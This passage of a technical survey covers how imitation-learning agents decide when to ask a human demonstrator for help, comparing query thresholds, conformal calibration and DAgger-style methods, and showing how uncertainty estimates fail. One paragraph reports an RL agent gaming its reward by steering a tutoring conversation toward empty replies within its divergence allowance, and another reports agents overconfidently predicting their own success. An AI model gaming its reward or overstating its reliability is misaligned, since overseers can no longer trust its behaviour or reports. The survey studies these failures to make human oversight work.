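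A larger κ costs more queries and leads to fewer mistakes. Let γ be a margin between the probabilities of the two labels, T_γ the number of steps with a smaller margin than that, and N the number of queries. The expected number of mistakes beyond those of a predictor that knows the true probabilities is at most

γT_γ + (2 + e) × ⌈1/κ⌉! × (8/γ²)^(1/κ) + (1 + 2/e) × (8d/γ²) × ln(1 + N/d)

for whichever γ gives the smallest total. The middle term carries most of the effect of κ. Here it is for ten features, a million steps and a margin of 0.5, meaning that one label is at least 75% likely:

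| κ | Queries, about d × T^κ | Middle term of the mistake bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 320 | 120 million |
| 0.5 | 10,000 | 9,700 |
| 0.75 | 320,000 | 960 |
| 1 | every step | 150 |

At κ = 0.25 the bound is far above the number of steps, so it is uninformative. Of the values in the table, only κ = 0.5 gives a useful bound with a small share of queries.

A falling threshold also resolves small doubts that a fixed threshold would never resolve. In the plant example, where θ is 0.01, an imitator with a threshold of 1/√t ignores the doubt for the first 10,000 steps. It then queries at every step until a check exposes the wrong model, which takes about 100 queries on average.

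A threshold that falls faster gives stronger protection. Suppose the imitator always queries at step 1 and afterwards whenever θ is above 1/t². While the true model is in the top set, acting alone at step t raises a history's probability relative to the demonstrator by a factor of at most 1/(1 − 1/t²). These factors multiply to 2 over an endless run, so no event becomes more than twice as likely as under the demonstrator. But by step 1,000 the imitator asks about any disagreement larger than one in a million. This makes 1/t² an extremely cautious threshold, even though it would give almost no supervision as a floor on the query probability.

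Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues also describe a random version, in which the learner asks with probability r^((1−κ)/κ). The learner doesn't need to know the horizon or the step number, because the probability falls only as answers come in. With κ = 1/2, the probability is r, and a learner that keeps seeing the same example makes about 1,400 queries in a million steps.

Putting all the queries at the start wouldn't achieve the same thing because, as they point out, an adversary could present uninformative examples during that period. An opening block of demonstrations has the same weakness if the imitator stops asking afterwards.

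Another version of their algorithm aims for a chosen accuracy, with an overall failure probability of δ. It gives step t a share of δ/(t(t + 1)), and the shares add up to no more than δ however long the run lasts. On artificial data, this version was much more accurate than its bounds suggested, so for the remaining tests they dropped the dependence on t, even though the proof needs it.

The theory assumes that the sequence of examples is fixed in advance. This is a serious gap, because an imitator's own actions affect what it sees next. Dekel, Gentile and Sridharan prove bounds for examples that adapt to the learner's behaviour in *Robust Selective Sampling From Single And Multiple Teachers*. Both results still bound only average mistakes.

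### When nobody knows how long the run will be

A designer who wants to use settings calculated from T can guess T and revise the guess. Plaut and his co-authors mention this standard doubling trick in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*. The agent begins with the settings for, for example, 1,000 steps. After those steps, it switches to the settings for 2,000 steps, then 4,000, and so on. With n = 1, this takes about 47% more coin-flip queries than knowing T from the start.

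That works well for reward, where the aim is only for the average loss to vanish. It works less well for catastrophe, because the agent can't later undo the risk it took in the first block of 1,000 steps. Adding up the blocks' regret bounds gives about six times the bound for the first block, logarithms aside, however long the run continues, so the total risk stops growing but doesn't go to zero. A designer who uses doubling should therefore make the first block long, which means starting with a strict distance threshold.

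A constant α avoids the problem, as does a threshold that uses only the current step.

### When the demonstrator changes

Plaut and colleagues assume a mentor whose policy never changes, and the t^(−κ) rule assumes fixed label probabilities for each example. Sekhari and colleagues also assume one fixed function describes the expert. In practice, a human demonstrator's policy can change over time, because people change their habits and employers replace one person with another.

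Cohen and colleagues allow more change over time, because their demonstrator models can depend on the whole history. "Does A until step 5,000, then B" counts as a single model. But suppose the collection contains one such model for every possible step, and α is small enough to keep them all. At each step, one model predicts that the change happens now, so the imitator must query constantly to be sure of catching the change when it happens. If α is large enough to drop these models, the imitator can keep copying the old behavior after the change without asking.

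A floor on the query probability lets the imitator see the new behaviour, but the old answers still count. Suppose the imitator has only the two models of the earlier example, with α at 10⁻¹⁴, and the demonstrator follows Model 1 for a million steps before switching to Model 2. By then a constant 1% floor has collected about 10,000 answers, and Model 1 leads Model 2 by more than 3,300. Nearly all of that lead has to disappear before Model 2 can return to the top set, which takes another 10,000 answers, or another million steps. It takes three million steps with a floor of 1/√t, and more than a trillion with a floor of 1/t.

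A designer can detect the change much sooner from recent answers. Under Model 1, about 67 of the last 100 answers should be A, but after the switch only about 33 are. The 1% floor collects 100 new answers in 10,000 steps, while 1/√t needs about 100,000 steps at that stage of the run. With 1/t, the 100 answers would never arrive in practice. A designer who expects the demonstrator to change should therefore keep the floor constant and either give old answers less weight or discard them once recent answers stop fitting the model.

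## Setting a threshold from a budget of human time or a target error rate

The threshold for an uncertainty score depends on what the score measures. If it is a probability of error, the designer can calculate the threshold from the costs of errors and queries. If it is a distance or a variance, there is no obvious way to convert it into money or time, so designers usually start from the number of queries people can answer.

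### Pricing a query

The imitator should query when the expected loss from acting alone is greater than the price of a query. Let p be the probability that its action is wrong, L the loss from a wrong action, and c the price of a query. The rule is to query when

p × L > c

which means that the line on p is c/L.

Suppose an imitator approves payments. A wrong payment costs $50 to correct, and an answer takes two minutes of a clerk's time, worth $1. The imitator should therefore ask when the chance of error is above 1/50, or 2%. If the chance is 5%, acting alone has an expected loss of $2.50, so the imitator should ask. If it is 1%, the expected loss is 50 cents, so the imitator should act alone.

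If the clerk is also wrong with probability q, asking lowers the chance of a mistake by only p − q, so the imitator should ask when (p − q) × L > c. With q at 1%, the threshold rises to 3%. But the imitator also learns from each answer. If an answer prevents 50 cents' worth of later mistakes on average, the net cost of a query is 50 cents and the threshold falls back to 2%.

Using a single threshold for every decision makes sense only if all mistakes cost about the same. For a payment where a mistake would cost $5,000, the threshold is 0.02% (ignoring the clerk's mistakes). Few uncertainty estimates are precise enough to distinguish 0.02% from 0.2%, so for decisions where errors would be severe, the cost rule usually means asking every time.

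### Working back from a budget

People often find it easier to agree on how much time the demonstrator should spend answering queries than on how bad a mistake would be. Suppose the imitator makes 10,000 decisions a day and the demonstrator has time to answer queries about 200 of them, or 2%. The designer logs the uncertainty scores over a typical period and sets the threshold at the 98th percentile, so that 2% of the logged scores are above it. This works with any uncertainty score, because only the order of the scores matters.

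The rule keeps the query rate on target only while new scores resemble the logged ones. If new situations push 6% of scores above the threshold, the demonstrator gets 600 queries a day instead of 200. At two minutes each, answering them takes 20 hours a day instead of just under seven.

A short log gives an unreliable threshold even when no new situations arise. With 1,000 independent scores, only 20 are above the 98th percentile, and the true share of scores above that threshold could easily be from 1.2% to 3%, or between 120 and 300 queries a day. Scores from neighbouring steps tend to be similar, so 1,000 consecutive steps give a less reliable estimate than 1,000 independent ones.

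Recalculating the percentile would bring the load back to 200, but the imitator would act alone in two thirds of the cases it would otherwise have asked about. As with α, it is safer to give the imitator fewer decisions, here about 3,300 a day, until it has learned more.

The cost rule can show whether a budget is sensible. If the imitator is wrong 10% of the time when its score is at the threshold, and a mistake costs $50, then each query just below the threshold would prevent about $5 of losses for $1 of the clerk's time, so the budget is too small.

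### How the early systems set their lines

DAgger has the expert label every state. SafeDAgger (2016) reduces this labelling by training a classifier to predict when the imitator's action would differ from the expert's by more than a set threshold. The expert takes over when the classifier predicts such a difference and keeps control until it classifies the situation as safe again.

EnsembleDAgger lets the imitator act only if its predicted difference from the expert is below one threshold and the variance among several networks is below another. LazyDAgger uses one threshold to start expert control and another to end it. In a comparison by Zhao, Simmons and colleagues (2024) in *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning*, the expert took over from LazyDAgger when the predicted difference between their actions exceeded 0.03, and gave control back only when the actual difference fell below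 0.003.

Zhao and colleagues had to lower SafeDAgger's threshold to 0.01 to get a similar number of early interventions from it. Firouzkouhi and colleagues left LazyDAgger out of their main comparison because, in pilot tests, it was so sensitive to its settings that it often stopped querying and made no further progress.

According to *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026), the imitator in ThriftyDAgger asks for help in states that are novel to an ensemble of networks or risky according to a learned estimate of task success, and an intervention budget sets both thresholds. The method can exceed its budget. When Firouzkouhi and colleagues set targets of 10%, 25% and 40% on three simulated robot tasks, it made 9.8%, 27.6% and 64.5% of the queries that DAgger made by asking at every step.

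### Conformal prediction and a line set once

Conformal prediction is a way of choosing a percentile that comes with a guarantee. Suppose a program predicts delivery times, and we know the sizes of its last 99 errors. The program should put a margin around its next prediction so that the true time falls outside it at most 10% of the time (the target error rate).

The margin is the 90th smallest of the 99 errors. If the next error comes from the same process as the others, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when all 100 errors are sorted. It exceeds the margin only if it is among the ten largest, which has a probability of 10%.

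With N recorded errors, the margin is the mth smallest of them, where m is (N + 1) × (1 − target error rate), rounded up. A target error rate of 5% needs at least 19 recorded errors, because m is larger than N when there are fewer.

The guarantee holds for any prediction program, though a bad one gets a wide margin. It requires the recorded cases and the new one to be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them would not change their joint probabilities. It also holds only on average. If nine tenths of cases are routine, a margin that is right in 95% of those and 45% of the rest is right 90% of the time overall.

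CRSAIL, by Firouzkouhi and colleagues, applies the same procedure to their distance score, the distance to the fifth-nearest state that the expert has labelled. They run the initial imitator, record the distances and set the threshold at the conformal percentile. An "error" here is a state whose distance exceeds the threshold. Every such state triggers a query, so the target error rate serves as a nominal query rate. Calibration needs no labels from the expert.

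The exchangeability assumption doesn't hold for the imitator, because neighbouring states resemble each other and its behaviour changes as it trains. Firouzkouhi and colleagues therefore describe the guarantee as an idealized reference. They also calibrate only once. Recalibrating with the latest imitator would keep about the same share of states above the threshold, so the query rate wouldn't fall as the imitator learned.

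They tested the effect of the target on Pusher, a simulated task in which a robot arm pushes a cylinder to a goal. Each setting had 25 runs of 2,000 steps, and a run succeeded if the imitator's average reward reached 95% of the expert's.

| Target error rate | Steps with a query | Successful runs out of 25 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 8% | 16 |
| 70% | 15% | 24 |
| 80% | 16% | 19 |
| 90% | 23% | 24 |
| 93% | 28% | 25 |
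| 99% | 61% | 25 |

A higher target leads to more queries, but it is a poor predictor of how many. With the target at 93%, the threshold is at the 7th percentile of the initial distances, so at first nearly every state looks new. As labelled states accumulate, the distances shrink and the query rate falls. The guarantee is an upper limit, so a query rate of 28% doesn't contradict it, but someone planning staff time would need a pilot run to estimate the actual rate.

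For the main comparison, they chose targets of 93% or 95%:

| Task | CRSAIL | ThriftyDAgger | EnsembleDAgger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a double pendulum | 3.4% | 9.8% | 10.0% |
| Pusher | 28.3% | 64.5% | 54.2% |
| Hopper, a one-legged robot | 36.7% | 27.6% | 86.2% |

Each figure is a share of the number of queries DAgger made. CRSAIL succeeded in 74 of 75 runs, while ThriftyDAgger succeeded in 17 of 25 on Pusher. Hopper is harder for a distance score because the expert usually falls after a few hops, so some familiar states are bad. The experts in all three tasks were trained programs, so the results don't measure human fatigue.

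### A margin that follows the demonstrator

CRSAIL's threshold stays the same if the demonstrator's habits change. Zhao and colleagues designed ConformalDAgger to detect such changes. The imitator puts a margin around each action it proposes and adjusts the margin according to whether the demonstrator's action falls inside it.

If the imitator saw the demonstrator's action at every step, the update would be

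new margin = old margin + γ × (miss − target error rate)

where miss is 1 if the demonstrator's action was outside the margin and 0 if it was inside, and γ is a step size. With a target of 10%, each miss widens the margin by 0.9γ and each hit narrows it by 0.1γ. One miss in ten keeps it steady, and anything more makes it grow.

Since answers arrive only at some steps, ConformalDAgger divides γ by the probability of getting an answer at that step, and does not change the margin when there is no answer. If γ is 0.01 and that probability is 20%, a miss widens the margin by 0.045 and a hit narrows it by 0.005. Answers come at one step in five and each counts five times as much, so the margin changes at the same average rate as it would with an answer at every step.

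Zhao and colleagues give a bound on how far the average error rate can be from the target after T steps. With a constant γ and a constant answer probability p, it is

(B + γ/p)/(γT)

where B is the largest possible error. With B = 1 and the numbers above, this is 105/T, or about one percentage point after 10,000 steps. It can hold only on average over which answers happen to arrive, because in a run with no answers the margin never moves. After 100 steps the bound is useless. In their simulation a task lasts at most 100 steps, and the margins start afresh in each episode. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that real deployments are finite, and rely on experiments to show that the method is useful.

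The width of the margin, u, then serves as the uncertainty score. In the simulation, the robot queries with probability

1/(1 + e^(−100(u − 0.06)))

which is 2% at a width of 0.02, 50% at 0.06 and 98% at 0.10. On a real robot they use a fixed line at 0.07. They tuned the 0.06 by hand so that the robot would ask few questions in the early episodes. The conformal update controls the width of the margin, but it makes no promise about the number of queries.

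The simulated robot carries a cup to a place the expert prefers. After ten demonstrations, it runs for 15 episodes in which the expert answers its queries and also steps in unprompted 20% of the time. In one version of the test, the expert's preferred place changes at episode 5. The share of steps with expert help then rose from about 20% to 60% with ConformalDAgger but stayed near 30% with EnsembleDAgger. The expert's actions fell outside ConformalDAgger's margins at most 40% of the time, and later about 20%. With three standard deviations as the margin, they fell outside EnsembleDAgger's up to 100% of the time, and later 40%. When the expert's preference didn't change, the methods performed about equally well.

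The real robot wiped a marker line off a whiteboard. A person first demonstrated 50 straight wipes and later switched to a zigzag. After the switch, ConformalDAgger requested up to about 35 timesteps of help, and the robot retrained with it made a clearer zigzag than those trained with EnsembleDAgger or SafeDAgger. LazyDAgger's requests followed a similar pattern but didn't come in every episode.

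These results depend on the unprompted help, which acts as a minimum random query rate of 20% and lets even a robot with a narrow margin detect the change. On the real robot, the interface produced this help by prompting the person at random. At 10,000 decisions a day, that rate would mean 2,000 random queries, in addition to any the robot made because it was unsure.

A coverage guarantee is also much weaker than a bound on the divergence between whole histories. With 90% coverage, the demonstrator's action falls outside the margin on about 10 steps in 100. If these misses were independent, only about one in 38,000 runs of 100 steps would have none. The misses might also be concentrated in the most dangerous situations. A single action that the demonstrator would never take can make the KL divergence infinite while barely changing the coverage. A limit on the query rate is a weaker guarantee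 still, because an imitator can keep to a 2% budget without asking about the decisions where it most needs help.

### Choosing how many failures to catch

A designer may care less about coverage than about how many mistakes the imitator makes without asking first. *ASKDAGGER* (Luijkx, Ajanovic and colleagues, 2025) lets the designer choose a sensitivity, which is the share of the imitator's would-be failures that trigger a query. The designer can instead choose a specificity, which is the share of the imitator's sound decisions that it carries out without asking, or a minimum success rate for the imitator and teacher together.

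The difficulty is that nobody checks the decisions the imitator makes alone, so the number of missed failures is unknown. ASkDAgger estimates it like this:

1. It takes a window of recent decisions that includes enough checked failures, at least 15 in the robot simulations.
2. It adjusts the older uncertainty scores for the training that the imitator has had since.
3. It fits a logistic curve to the checked decisions, giving the probability of failure at each score.
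4. For each unchecked decision, it draws "failure" or "success" at random with the probability from the curve.
5. It finds the line that would give the chosen sensitivity on this completed record.

It repeats the last two operations several times and uses the median line.

The imitator also queries the teacher at random, with a fixed probability r, so that the curve has some data at low scores. These queries catch some failures too. If the threshold catches a share s of all failures, the total sensitivity is s + r(1 − s). To reach a total sensitivity of 90% when r is 20%, the threshold has to catch 87.5% of failures.

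Luijkx and colleagues first tested the method on a classifier learning to read handwritten digits. It received 128 images at a time, 60,000 in all, and got the correct label only when it queried. The random query probability was 10%. They tried nine targets from 10% to 90% for each type of setting and repeated each test ten times. The method kept sensitivity and specificity close to each of the nine targets. With a target success rate, the classifier queried less often as it improved. They then trained simulated robot arms to pick up and place objects according to written instructions, with ten imitators per setting and 300 demonstrations for each. With a target of 90%, sensitivity stayed near that level on every task.

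Under a fixed sensitivity target, the number of missed failures grows with the imitator's error rate. If the imitator would be wrong on 5% of 10,000 decisions, a sensitivity of 90% leaves 50 failures without a query. If it would be wrong on 20%, the same sensitivity leaves 200. A target success rate of 99% would keep the total at about 100 in both cases, assuming the estimates are right. Neither target limits the number of queries. If the score is unrelated to failure, the imitator has to query on 90% of all decisions to catch 90% of its failures.

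ASkDAgger also reduces the teacher's work per query. The imitator shows the teacher what it plans to do, and the teacher can approve the plan instead of demonstrating the action. If the robot was about to pick up the wrong object, the teacher can relabel the plan as a correct demonstration for that object. In the robot simulations, the teacher had to give far fewer demonstrations from scratch than with the other methods. Less work per query lowers the threshold in the cost rule, so the imitator can ask about smaller risks.

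### Interruptions, and when to hand control back

The time a demonstrator spends on queries depends on how they are grouped as well as how many there are. Suppose each of 200 queries takes 30 seconds to answer, but the demonstrator first needs two minutes to understand the situation. If the queries arrive one by one, they take 500 minutes, of which only 100 are spent answering. If they arrive in 20 runs of ten, and the demonstrator needs the two minutes only once per run, they take 140 minutes. Using separate thresholds for starting and stopping queries makes such runs more likely. Even if this doubled the number of queries to 400, still in 20 runs, they would take 240 minutes, less than half the time needed for 200 queries arriving one by one.

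A percentile of single-step scores doesn't determine how many tasks will be interrupted. If 2% of scores are above the threshold and they occur independently, 87% of tasks that last 100 steps will include at least one query. If the high scores come in runs, fewer tasks will include one.

*Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) uses a percentile to decide when help starts and a separate rule to decide when it stops. A network is trained to predict when a human would step in. Its target is −1 for the expert's actions and +1 for imitator actions that differ too much from the expert's. The training also carries high scores back to earlier steps, so the imitator can ask before it makes a mistake. Without this step, the success rate on a driving task fell from 82% to 57%.

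The expert takes over when the score is above the 95th percentile of scores in states where the imitator was in control. The method recalculates this percentile after each demonstration. The expert gives control back when the squared difference between the expert's action and the imitator's is no more than its average over the earlier demonstrations.

Each method in the comparison could use up to 2,000 steps of expert help. In one task the imitator had to drive through heavy traffic to its destination, and in the other it had to find its way through four rooms.

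| Method | Expert's share, driving | Success, driving | Expert's share, rooms | Success, rooms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive Intervention Mechanism | 24% | 82% | 9% | 63% |
| ThriftyDAgger | 21% | 58% | 27% | 42% |
| EnsembleDAgger | 55% | 60% | 36% | 38% |

The expert succeeded 84% of the time in the driving task and 78% in the rooms. The Adaptive Intervention Mechanism therefore nearly matched its driving expert, but a threshold meant to select 5% of states gave the expert control of 24% of the steps. The threshold determines when a takeover starts but doesn't limit how long it lasts. If the imitator hands over control at 5% of its decisions and the expert keeps it for six steps on average, the expert controls 24% of the steps. A designer with a budget in hours therefore has to measure how long takeovers last as well as how many there are.

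The first two runs also need a person to watch throughout to provide data for the network. In the experiments, a trained program filled this and every other expert role. Cai and colleagues did no study with people, so they couldn't measure how much the interruptions would burden a human expert.

A takeover can also come too early or too late. *TimelyDAgger* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) takes the highest score from each successful run and sets the initial threshold at a percentile of those scores, rather than of the scores from every step. It then adjusts the threshold after each takeover. If the expert begins by undoing the robot's last movement, the request came too late, and the method lowers the threshold by a fixed percentage. If the expert does what the robot would have done anyway, the request came too early, and the method raises the threshold. On 11 simulated manipulation tasks,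 robots trained this way succeeded more often in most settings than robots trained by other methods with the same number of expert actions.

Some models include a cost for switching control between human and machine. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (2026) assigns separate costs to human time and to each change of control. In its baseline simulations, a higher fixed cost of human control led to less human time but more effort while the human was in charge. *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams* (2026) derives a threshold for how inclined the human must be to intervene before an override is worthwhile. In the simplest case, the threshold depends only on the ratio of the human's switching cost to the machine's, and it is 0.5 when the two are equal and rises as the human's cost grows.

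A budget that counts only takeovers can also understate the human work a system needs. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* points out that people may spend less effort controlling a robot but more on demonstrations, outcome labels, audits and calibration.

### Asking only when the answer will help

All these thresholds depend on how likely the imitator is to fail or how unfamiliar its situation is. The cost rule also includes q, the chance that the demonstrator would fail too. *When and What to Teach* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) builds a query rule around the teacher's chance of success. The imitator is a small language model that carries out tasks on web pages, and the teacher is GPT-4o, a larger model that costs money to call.

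When the small model fails at a task, the system looks up the most similar past failures and calculates the share that the teacher went on to solve, giving closer matches more weight. It calls the teacher if this share is at least 35% on one set of tasks, or 30% on another. It also calls the teacher if it has too few similar cases, so that it doesn't give up on kinds of task it has hardly tried.

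Zhang and colleagues tested this on a sequence of 125 tasks and another of 150, using two training methods on each. The teacher alone could solve 84 of the 125 tasks and 73 of the 150. Combined with a method for shortening the training examples, the rule reduced calls by 22.6% on average. The small model solved 3 more tasks at its first attempt in one of the four comparisons and 2 to 4 fewer in the others.

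They also replayed 111 recorded failures, 40 of which the teacher could solve. With 85 calls, the rule found 35 of the 40, a small improvement over the about 31 that choosing 85 failures at random would have found. The rule doesn't cap the total number of calls, so anyone with a fixed budget still has to tune the threshold.

Because the call comes after the failure, it can only help with later tasks. An imitator that can't start again needs a different response when its demonstrator is also likely to fail. Suppose the imitator would be wrong 40% of the time and the clerk 35%, and a mistake costs $50. A query reduces the expected loss by $2.50, so it is worth paying $1 for under the cost rule, but the expected loss is still $17.50. If the imitator can postpone or refuse the decision, doing so is probably better than acting or asking.

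Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, consider both whether a robot exploring a tunnel needs help and whether its remote human operator can provide it. Their fixed-threshold baseline raises an alert when the robot moves less than 4 centimetres in 12 seconds, or when the area it has explored doesn't grow for 10 seconds. It ignores whether the operator can help. Another baseline asks only if the robot's predicted progress without help is below 0.2 and the predicted benefit of help is above 0.2, both on scales from 0 to 1.

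Their own method learns when to ask from 134 recorded missions, using rewards. An intervention that leads to progress earns between 6 and 11 points, and one that doesn't loses 1 point. An alert that the operator ignores loses 1 point if the robot then makes progress by itself and earns 1 if it stays stuck. These rewards are a version of the cost rule, and they make it worth risking several useless interruptions for one that works.

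Jiang and colleagues tested the policy in simulation and then with people supervising a real robot. They report that it explored more efficiently and raised fewer unnecessary alerts than the fixed thresholds. It helped novices most and did not make experts perform worse.

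## When the uncertainty estimate is wrong

The guarantees about the model cut-off α assume that the imitator computes its posterior weights exactly. It could do this for the small collection of models in the travel-agent simulation, but it can't for a neural network, where every setting of the internal numbers, or parameters, is a separate model of the demonstrator. If a network had a million parameters and each could take only two values, the number of models would have about 300,000 digits.

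Cohen and colleagues write in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that nobody has yet trained a leading language model to work like their cautious imitator. For now, designers use substitutes for the exact posterior that take less computation, and a threshold that would be safe with the exact posterior can be unsafe with a substitute.

### What stands in for the exact posterior

An ensemble measures uncertainty by how much its networks disagree. The networks start from different random settings and often learn from different samples of the data. Dropout needs only one network; it switches off random parts of that network on each pass and measures uncertainty by how much the resulting answers vary. DropoutDAgger and EnsembleDAgger, both of which Luijkx and colleagues cite, have "a Bayesian approach" in their titles, though neither technique applies Bayes' rule to a list of models.

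A variational approximation takes a simple family of distributions over the parameters, such as an independent bell curve for each one, and finds the member of that family closest to the true posterior. The Laplace approximation finds the best-fitting parameter values, measures how quickly the fit worsens around them, and puts one bell curve there.

Variational inference and the Laplace approximation can both make the imitator too certain. Suppose the true posterior is bell-shaped and two parameters have a correlation of 0.9. The usual variational fit, which uses an independent curve for each parameter, then gives each one only 19% of its true variance. Narrowing the true posterior that much would take about five times as much data. The Laplace approximation may get the width of its one peak right but miss a second peak, which represents another explanation of the demonstrator that fits just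 as well.

### Evidence that counts more than once

Suppose the imitator counts every answer λ times. Bayes' rule corresponds to λ = 1. A larger λ can arise by accident. For example, a robot that records 30 frames a second may treat one decision by its demonstrator as 30 separate decisions.

If two models have equal prior weight, the correct odds between them are the ratio of the probabilities they gave to the demonstrator's answers. Counting each answer λ times raises that ratio to the power λ, so a model drops out when its correct weight falls to about α^(1/λ) instead of the cut-off α. For λ = 2, a cut-off of 10⁻⁶ works like one of 10⁻³.

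The table shows what this does in the two-model example, with α at 10⁻⁶ and Model 1 true.

| λ | Effective cut-off | Lead at which a model drops out | Average queries | Chance of losing the true model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 10⁻¹² | 40 | 120 | 1 in a trillion |
| 1 | 10⁻⁶ | 20 | 60 | 1 in a million |
| 2 | 10⁻³ | 10 | 30 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 5 | 0.06 | 4 | 11 | 6% |
| 10 | 0.25 | 2 | 4 | 20% |
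| 20 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 33% |

When λ is 20 or more, the imitator's conclusion depends entirely on the first answer, and it is wrong one time in three. The robot with 30 frames a second would have this problem.

A similar result holds for larger collections whose models start with equal weights. When λ is at least 1, the overcounted weight of the true model is never less than its correct weight raised to the power λ. So if the overcounted weight is below α, the correct weight is below α^(1/λ), and the limit on the chance of failure becomes α^(1/λ)/w instead of α/w. A designer who sets α to 0.0001 when w is 0.01 expects a failure chance of at most 1%, but with λ = 2 the limit is 100%.

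Undercounting evidence is less harmful than overcounting it. At λ = 1/2, the imitator makes twice as many queries as it needs to, and someone will probably complain. Overcounting is harder to catch because the queries stop early, which looks like fast learning.

### What an ensemble leaves out

An ensemble of M equally weighted members can't represent a weight below 1/M. With five members, lowering α from 0.2 to 10⁻¹⁴ therefore changes nothing. Representing a model with a weight of one in a million would take a million members.

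Suppose the right behaviour in some situation has 10% of the posterior probability. Five independent draws from the posterior all miss it with probability 0.9⁵, or 59%. It takes 29 draws to have a 95% chance of including it, and 299 if its share is 1%. Real ensembles may well do worse, since networks trained on the same data are not independent draws. If no member behaves correctly, reweighting the members after each answer can't help, so the designer has to retrain them or add new ones.

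In an unfamiliar situation, the model that matters may have a very small weight. In one proof, Cohen and colleagues take any model of the demonstrator and build a second one that makes the same predictions until some event first happens, then behaves differently. If describing the switch takes 20 extra bits, the second model keeps about a millionth of the first one's weight until the event, because no amount of earlier data can tell the two apart. If the first model has most of the weight, an exact imitator with α at 10⁻⁷ would keep both and query when the event happened, but five networks would almost certainly all be versions of the first.

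Ensembles can also ask too much. Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, compared EnsembleDAgger with their own system, in which a vision-language model checks what the robot's proposed actions would achieve. On a cup-placing task, a block-insertion task and a simulated assembly task, human intervention took up 16%, 26% and 27% of the steps with EnsembleDAgger. With their system, it took up about 6%, 5% and 6%. Their explanation is like the criticism by Firouzkouhi and colleagues: a robot can grasp a cup in several ways that all work. (They counted a question in words as a single step of intervention, which favours their system, since it asks such questions and EnsembleDAgger doesn't.)

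A threshold that suits one kind of learner may also fail with another. *Disagreement-Regularized Imitation Learning for Image-Based Continuous Control with Gaussian and Beta Policies* (2026) describes a learner that loses reward when an ensemble's disagreement exceeds a threshold, set at a high percentile of the ensemble's disagreement on the expert's own data. When the learner's actions followed a beta distribution but the ensemble still used Gaussian ones, disagreement often stayed below the threshold and the learner earned reward almost everywhere. If the same threshold had controlled queries, the learner would have made hardly any. Cai and colleagues object more generally that a preset threshold on ensemble variance can't adapt as the imitator changes.

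### Members that agree and are wrong

Five networks that all learned to drive in daylight may output the same wrong action at night. Their disagreement is then zero, so the query probability is zero too.

Models can agree with each other and still be wrong. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave 100 programming tasks to agents built on GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, and had each model estimate in advance the chance that its own agent would succeed. The three models made the same pass-or-fail prediction on 87% of the tasks, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right. The models came from three different companies, so using separately developed models in an ensemble doesn't guarantee independent errors. The models were predicting their agents' success rather than a demonstrator's choices, so the figures don't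 carry over directly to an ensemble of imitators.

When Kaddour and colleagues instead had the models look for bugs in the finished work before estimating, agreement fell to 44% and the share of correct agreements rose to 38%, so the lower agreement gave a better warning signal.

An alternative is to measure how familiar a situation is. Huang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *VLAConf*, do this for robots with a method based on coin flips:

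1. For every moment in the successful demonstrations, generate a list of random numbers, each +1 or −1.
2. Train a small network to predict the list from the robot's internal picture of that moment.
3. Since the numbers are random, the best prediction for a kind of moment that occurs n times is the average of n lists. The average squared size of its entries is about 1/n.
4. Treat a large prediction as a sign that the demonstrations rarely covered this kind of moment.

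Although this score doesn't rely on disagreement among several networks, it can still rate a dangerous situation as familiar because it depends on which moments the network treats as similar.

Members can also share a subtler error. Neural networks usually turn their scores into probabilities with a formula that never gives exactly zero, so even the lowest of the five members' probabilities for an action is positive. If the demonstrator would never take a certain action but the lowest probability is one in a million, the imitator has about a 63% chance of taking it at least once in a million steps. The exact method avoids this because the true model, which gives the action zero probability, is in the top set.

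An experiment by Cohen and colleagues shows that this excess probability can be substantial. They trained an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation and rewarded it when the student's replies sounded positive. They also limited the KL divergence between its behaviour and that of Mixtral, a language model trained to predict text, to 10 nats over the whole conversation. The agent used nearly all of this allowance to steer towards empty replies, which scored as neutral. Ten nats corresponds to a factor of about 22,000, and Cohen and colleagues don't find it plausible that even one real teaching conversation in 22,000 goes like that. Mixtral therefore seems to have overestimated how often people behave in this simple but odd way. The agent found this pattern because it was searching for reward, whereas an imitator that only samples its actions would rarely produce it.

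### When no model is right

The only assumption Cohen and colleagues make about the demonstrator's policy is realizability. If it fails, no value of α can keep the true model in the top set.

Suppose the imitator has only the two models from the earlier example, which give A probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3, but the demonstrator picks A half the time. While both models are in the top set, the imitator matches the demonstrator exactly. It takes A on its own with probability 1/3 and through a query with probability 1/3 × 1/2, which adds up to 1/2. But the lead of A's over B's follows a random walk, so one model eventually drops out, after 400 queries on average when α is 10⁻⁶. The imitator then picks A either two thirds or one third of the time and never asks again.

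Lowering α to 10⁻¹⁴ delays this until about 2,200 queries, but it doesn't change the outcome. The imitator eventually becomes certain because Bayes' rule compares the models only with each other. If the demonstrator picks A 55% of the time, the imitator settles on Model 1 with a probability of about 98%, since it is the closer of the two, and then confidently picks A too often.

With a random query floor, the even-handed demonstrator would at least look odd, because the lead would keep wandering and the discarded model would repeatedly return to the top set. At 55%, however, the lead mostly grows, so the answers to the floor's queries would favor Model 1 over Model 2 even though both are wrong. Only comparing Model 1's prediction of 67% with the observed 55% would reveal the problem.

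### Measured calibration in agents and robots

A program is well calibrated if the events to which it gives a probability of 80% happen 80% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. The usual measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error, which *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) defines along with several alternatives. It groups predictions into bins by confidence and averages the gap between mean confidence and success rate in each bin, weighted by the number of predictions in the bin. If a robot reports 90% confidence on half its attempts and succeeds in 70% of those, and reports 60% on the rest and succeeds in 60% of them, its expected calibration error is 0.10.

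Calibration is separate from the ability to tell successes from failures. A common measure of that ability is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen success has higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure, which is 0.5 when confidence is assigned at random.

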